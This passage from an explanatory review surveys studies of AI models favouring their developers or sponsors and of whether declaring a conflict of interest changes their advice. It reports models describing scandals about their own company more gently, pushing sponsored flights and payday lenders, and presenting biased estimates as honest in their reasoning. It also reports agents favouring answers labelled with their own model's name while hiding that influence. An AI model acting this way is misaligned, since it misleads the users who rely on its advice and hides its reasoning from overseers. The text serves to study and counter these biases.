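| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

On the five-point scale, xAI's score comes to about 0.6 points and OpenAI's to about 0.14. Because the scores are relative, we can't tell whether xAI's models were too kind to xAI or the other models were too harsh. Either way, someone who asked only Grok about an xAI scandal would have got a milder account than someone who asked a rival's model.

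Part of Anthropic's score may come from Claude's doubts about whether the stories were true. A keyword search for such doubts flagged 22% of Claude's replies to stories about Anthropic and 9% of its replies to stories about other companies. Models sometimes doubt a story because it broke after their training ended, but the results hardly changed when Finke and Casper accounted for that.

OpenAI's models favoured their developer here but not in Betley and colleagues' forecasts. The two studies set different tasks, and a model could estimate the odds of a market crash impartially but describe a lawsuit a little gently. OpenAI's score is also small enough that a study with fewer answers could have missed the bias.

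For each of the four companies whose models showed favouritism, the newest of the three models was the least partial or tied for least partial. That may be real progress, but Finke and Casper point out that newer models may be better at recognising when they are being tested.

Of the 21 models, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 ever volunteered who had made them, and only in a small share of replies. Once, Opus 4.7 declined to say whether the user should boycott Anthropic because it had a conflict of interest. Erickson's proposed duty of loyalty would sometimes require such a refusal.

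Finke and Casper could not tell whether developers had trained this favouritism into their models on purpose, caused it by accident or neither. A company that did not know about the bias could not disclose it. It could only say that it had developed the model, which most users already know.

### Are the answers fairer when the model declares its interest?

People can feel freer to give biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest, and a model trained on human writing might have picked up the same habit. A model that writes "I have a conflict of interest" could equally well go on to produce the careful text that tends to follow such a sentence. The evidence so far shows how often disclosure and bias occur together, but not whether one causes the other.

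In Wu and colleagues' tests, the leading models that disclosed sponsorship more often also tended to recommend the sponsored flight more often:

| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Disclosed the sponsorship when raising that flight |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 63% |
| Qwen3 Next | 70% | 31% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 2% |

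The table covers only five models, which differ in many other ways, and its two columns come from separate tests. Still, a user who took disclosure as a sign of trustworthiness would have preferred Grok to Claude and got worse recommendations.

Claude Fable 5 showed a similar pattern in the career test. It mentioned a possible conflict of interest in 55% of answers when the job offer came from Anthropic and in 6% when Anthropic was the current employer. Its bias was also larger when the offer came from Anthropic. The simplest explanation is that the offer prompted both the bias and the mention. The mention would then be a useful warning, because it appeared more often when the bias was larger. The other models mentioned a conflict in fewer than 1% of answers, so users could infer nothing from the lack of a mention.

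*Advising or Convincing?* (2026) tested models that steered advice towards their own opinions. One model disclosed this in about half of its critical replies but still pressed its view. Declaring an opinion therefore does not guarantee balanced advice, though there was no comparison to show whether that model would have pressed its view harder if it had not made the disclosure.

Another test by Betley and colleagues suggests that a model can become less biased without becoming more open about its bias. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and said that money would go to a good cause if the answer fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. About 80% of the answers from Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were biased towards the good cause. Gemini's reasoning often disclosed this, while Claude's usually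 described the estimate as honest. Adding the standard instructions from Anthropic's chat service cut the bias by more than half in Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but did not consistently make their reasoning more open. The test involved a moral interest, and models may treat commercial interests differently.

A search found no experiment that varies the interest and the disclosure separately, though one may exist. The flight task would suit such an experiment. In half the conversations, the site would earn a commission only on the more expensive flight. In the other half, it would earn the same commission on both flights, so it would have much less reason to push the more expensive one. Within each half, some models would get no instruction about disclosure, others would have to begin by writing "This site earns a commission on bookings", which is true in every case, and the rest would be told that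 the site was already showing users that sentence.

The effect of the interest is the difference in how often the model recommends the more expensive flight under the two commission arrangements. If the shares were 50% and 5% without a declaration, the effect would be 45 percentage points. A rise to 55 points when the model wrote the declaration would suggest something like moral licensing, while a fall to 25 would suggest that declaring an interest makes a model more careful. The third group would show whether it matters that the model writes the declaration itself or only that the audience has seen one. About 800 answers per group would be enough to detect a change of 10 points, which would be a large experiment with people but is inexpensive with models.

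Testing for own-company bias would need only a small change to the design. A Claude model could begin its bubble forecast with "Anthropic made me", which is true whichever company the user plans to invest in. Betley and colleagues have also published their data, so someone could already check whether Fable 5's answers were more or less biased when it mentioned a conflict of interest. That would be weaker evidence, because the model chose when to mention one.

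Another possible starting point is *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a benchmark that uses Crawford and Sobel's model of a biased expert. The adviser sees a number between 0 and 1 and sends a message about it to someone whose interests differ from its own. The theory predicts how much a self-interested adviser would reveal, so researchers could measure whether declaring its interests made a model reveal more than predicted.

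### Labels that the model cannot leave out

Software can show a notice whatever the model writes, as with the separate ad boxes in ChatGPT, so the model cannot drop it. If the model also has no information about the notice, it cannot exaggerate to make up for the audience's suspicion. But a company could bring the exaggeration back by training the model on sales, because training would reward whatever sold products to people who had seen the notice.

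Software can't easily label ads that reach a model through other services. AI agents often search or shop by calling outside tools, some of which return paid items along with ordinary results. The model then decides which items to pass on, and whether to include their labels. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) checked 101,363 public tool servers in November 2026 and found signs of advertising on only 0.57%. Of the 6,499 ads they examined, 9.3% had an explicit label such as "sponsored". With the rest, users would often not know that an item was paid for even if the model passed on every label. They propose a standard field that marks each paid item, names the advertiser and gives the reason the tool selected it. The user's app could then display this information regardless of what the model writes. Tool operators would still have to fill in the field honestly.

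### Asking for a comparison

Some remedies reduce the bias itself, so it matters less whether the model discloses it. Betley and colleagues had coding agents pick the best of four answers to each question in two sets. The same model had written all four, but labels in the file attributed them to different models. Anthropic's agent favoured answers labelled Claude, and in one of the two sets OpenAI's agent favoured answers labelled GPT. Neither told the user that the labels had influenced it. When instructed to load only the questions and answers, both agents became unbiased, because they no longer saw the labels.

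Users cannot usually hide a sponsor from a model in this way, but Maier and colleagues found that they can leave it less room to favour one. They added a short request to the user's message in the flight task and measured how often models still recommended the sponsored flight:

| What the user added | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |
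| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight and do not discuss sponsorship | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Drop the booking-site role and act as an independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |

The table request works even if the user gets no notice of a sponsor and doesn't suspect there is one. The site's instruction to serve only the customer cut GPT-4o's rate from 45% to 26%, while the table request cut it to zero. Unlike the disclosure figures, this result barely depended on which model did the judging.

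The table may not be the main reason for the improvement. The request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that rule worked nearly as well without a table, at least in the open models. The user had in effect made the decision and left the model to look up the prices. This works for flights, where people can say what they want in a few words, but a patient choosing between two drugs usually can't. A sponsored model could also still choose which side effects to put in the table.

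The remedy also works only if the model is given the cheaper option. Maier and colleagues gave the models both flights, but a real site could remove a rival's flight before giving the model the list, and no request from the user would restore it.

Even a full and neutral table may not help if every option in it is bad. In one of Maier and colleagues' tests, a user in financial trouble asked for advice, and the prompt told the model to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost. The ten open models did so in 96% of replies and the two OpenAI models in all 200. Maier and colleagues did not try the table request in this test, but a fair comparison of payday lenders would still lead the user to a payday loan. In Wu and colleagues' version of the test, Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the lenders in at most 1% of replies, although its prompt also told it to promote them.
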